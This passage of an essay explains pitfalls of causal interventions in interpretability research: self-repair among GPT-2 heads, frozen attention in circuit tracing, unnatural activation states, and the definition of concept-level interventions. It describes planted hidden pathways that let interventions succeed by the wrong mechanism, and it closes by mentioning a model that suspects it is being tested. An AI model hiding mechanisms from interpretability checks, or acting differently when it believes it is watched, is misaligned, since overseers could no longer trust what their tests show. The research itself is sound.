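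In GPT-2, restoring one head that copies the correct name increased that name's lead over the wrong one by 2.575 logits, but removing the head from the original run reduced the lead by only 0.294. Some other heads behave like backups for the heads that copy names. One contributed 0.05 with those heads in place and 0.31 after the researchers ablated them. But three heads described as backups contributed about the same either way.

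Groups of heads show the same dependence. Earlier researchers had identified 26 of GPT-2's 144 heads as the circuit for this task. Ablating those 26 reduced the correct name's lead by 4.75, while ablating all 144 reduced it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads add 1.44 to the lead when the circuit is intact but subtract 1.08 when it is ablated. We therefore can't say how much they contribute "other things being equal" without specifying whether the circuit is intact or ablated.

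### Frozen attention in circuit tracing

Some methods freeze parts of the network to make it easier to analyse. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe one that Anthropic applied to its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute for the MLP layers. It has up to 30 million features, many of which respond to something a person can recognise, such as the word "digital". For a given prompt, they add a correction for the substitute's errors, so its output exactly matches the original model's.

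They then freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one, and the numbers the network divides by when it rescales its running totals. Both keep the values they had for that prompt. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, words and error corrections, which the researchers can draw as a graph to trace an answer back to the prompt. If attention could vary, one feature's contribution would depend on how the others changed the attention patterns, and the input could not be split as simply into separate contributions.

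The graph therefore shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but omits that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt". When the model picks 1945 from a list of possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph also omits how the model identified the right option. Ameisen and colleagues say they found many cases in which this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless".

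Their follow-up experiments can't fill this gap, because they also keep the attention patterns fixed when they change features in the original model. They do test other parts of the graph. One layer after a change, the substitute and the original responded in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew over later layers. The researchers suspect that the frozen rescaling is one reason the responses differ so much in size. Freezing it also removes one of the sources of self-repair found by Rushing and Nanda, who suggest freezing it during ablation.

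Later work also explains attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns by the features that interact to produce them, and adds these explanations to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) traces why each head attends where it does on a particular prompt.

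### States the network never reaches

Ameisen and colleagues often test their graphs by setting a feature to the negative of its usual value. The features are never negative in normal use, so this puts the model in a state that no prompt produces.

Unnatural states can arise even when every replacement value is natural. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) imagine a network whose natural states are pairs of numbers filling a disc of radius r centred on the origin. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the disc's edge, but combining the first number of one with the second of the other gives (r, r), which is outside it. They also tested three common intervention methods on real models, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

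This may be harmless, since later layers can ignore the difference. But it can also produce the expected answer for the wrong reason, as in Grant and colleagues' example of a network with three hidden units. The network assigns a state to class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero, and otherwise to class B. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the average A state and the average B state:

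| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B state (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B state (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, altered (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, altered (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

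Both altered states are classified as A. But the first is classified that way only because of unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural states, so the result doesn't show how the network normally recognises A. Averaging states can also mislead. The average of the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), for which all three units output zero, so the network classifies it as B.

One remedy is to keep altered activations close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues add a penalty for straying from natural activations that have the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the divergence from natural activations without making the intervention less accurate. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on activations and uses it to keep altered ones within the natural range, much as similar models keep altered photographs realistic.

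Even an intervention that keeps activations close to natural ones can succeed through the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the researchers knew which interventions succeeded only because of them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", successful interventions that relied on a planted pathway tended to leave the activation closer to its nearest natural neighbour than other successful interventions did.

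Liu and Chen had more success with a test applied further along in the network. It forces each later neuron back into the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The test therefore holds ranges fixed instead of exact values. It worked well when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range, but was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. A more elaborate version caught more of these cases on some models and tasks, but no version was reliable, and Liu and Chen regard the problem as open.

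In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one task and one kind of intervention. In that case, the researchers had a program search for a change that would produce the expected answer, but barred it from the directions that seemed to carry the real information. The results are reassuring for ordinary patching, although the test can miss unnatural combinations.

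### What counts as changing a concept?

Setting one neuron to zero is a precisely defined change, but researchers usually want to know about something larger, such as what the model would have written if it had not represented the subject of a sentence as plural. They then have to decide which changes to the activations count as meeting that condition.

Jørgensen and colleagues analyse this problem for causal models in general. One of their examples is total cholesterol, the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. Suppose a heart disease score equals 2 × LDL − HDL plus noise. Raising total cholesterol by 1 raises the score by 2 if the increase is all LDL, and lowers it by 1 if it is all HDL. A model that contains only the total predicts a rise of 0.5, which is wrong in both cases. A concept that depends on many activations can have the same problem, because there are many ways to change it.

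It is tempting to count only the changes that behave as the model says they should. That was Sofia's mistake when she rejected every experiment that didn't fit her prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it is hard to avoid, because four reasonable requirements together lead straight to it:

- If an action has the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
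- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- An action that creates dependencies the model doesn't allow counts as no intervention at all.

If we accept all four, every causal model that fits the ordinary observations passes every experiment, so we have to reject at least one. The search methods that Liu and Chen tested come close to this circularity, because they look for whatever change produces the expected answer. Researchers check the result on new examples, but a result that depends on a hidden pathway can pass that check too.

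One solution is to count only the simplest actions that bring about the change. To learn what smoking does to the heart, for example, we should not study people who take up exercise at the same time as smoking. The answer then depends on how we measure simplicity, just as Lewis's closest world depends on how we measure closeness. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine someone who can go to any of three places on the left, two with a reward and one with a penalty. Going left brings a reward two times in three if the simplest way to do it is to pick a place at random, but never if it is to walk to the nearest place, which has the penalty. They add that people at least share some sense of what a normal experiment looks like, but nobody has such a sense for making a language model more honest. Different training methods might all aim at honesty, and it isn't clear that they are the same intervention.

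McGrath and colleagues observe that neural networks almost reverse the usual situation in causal analysis. Usually we know what the variables mean, such as an applicant's salary and savings, but have to estimate how one affects the other. In a network we know every equation exactly, but most individual activations have no obvious meaning. Once someone specifies which activations to change, their new values and which parts to freeze, the network computes a single result, so there is no need to rank alternatives by similarity. We need such a ranking again when we ask what the model would have done if it had not suspected it was being tested, because many different patterns of activation might count as not suspecting a test.
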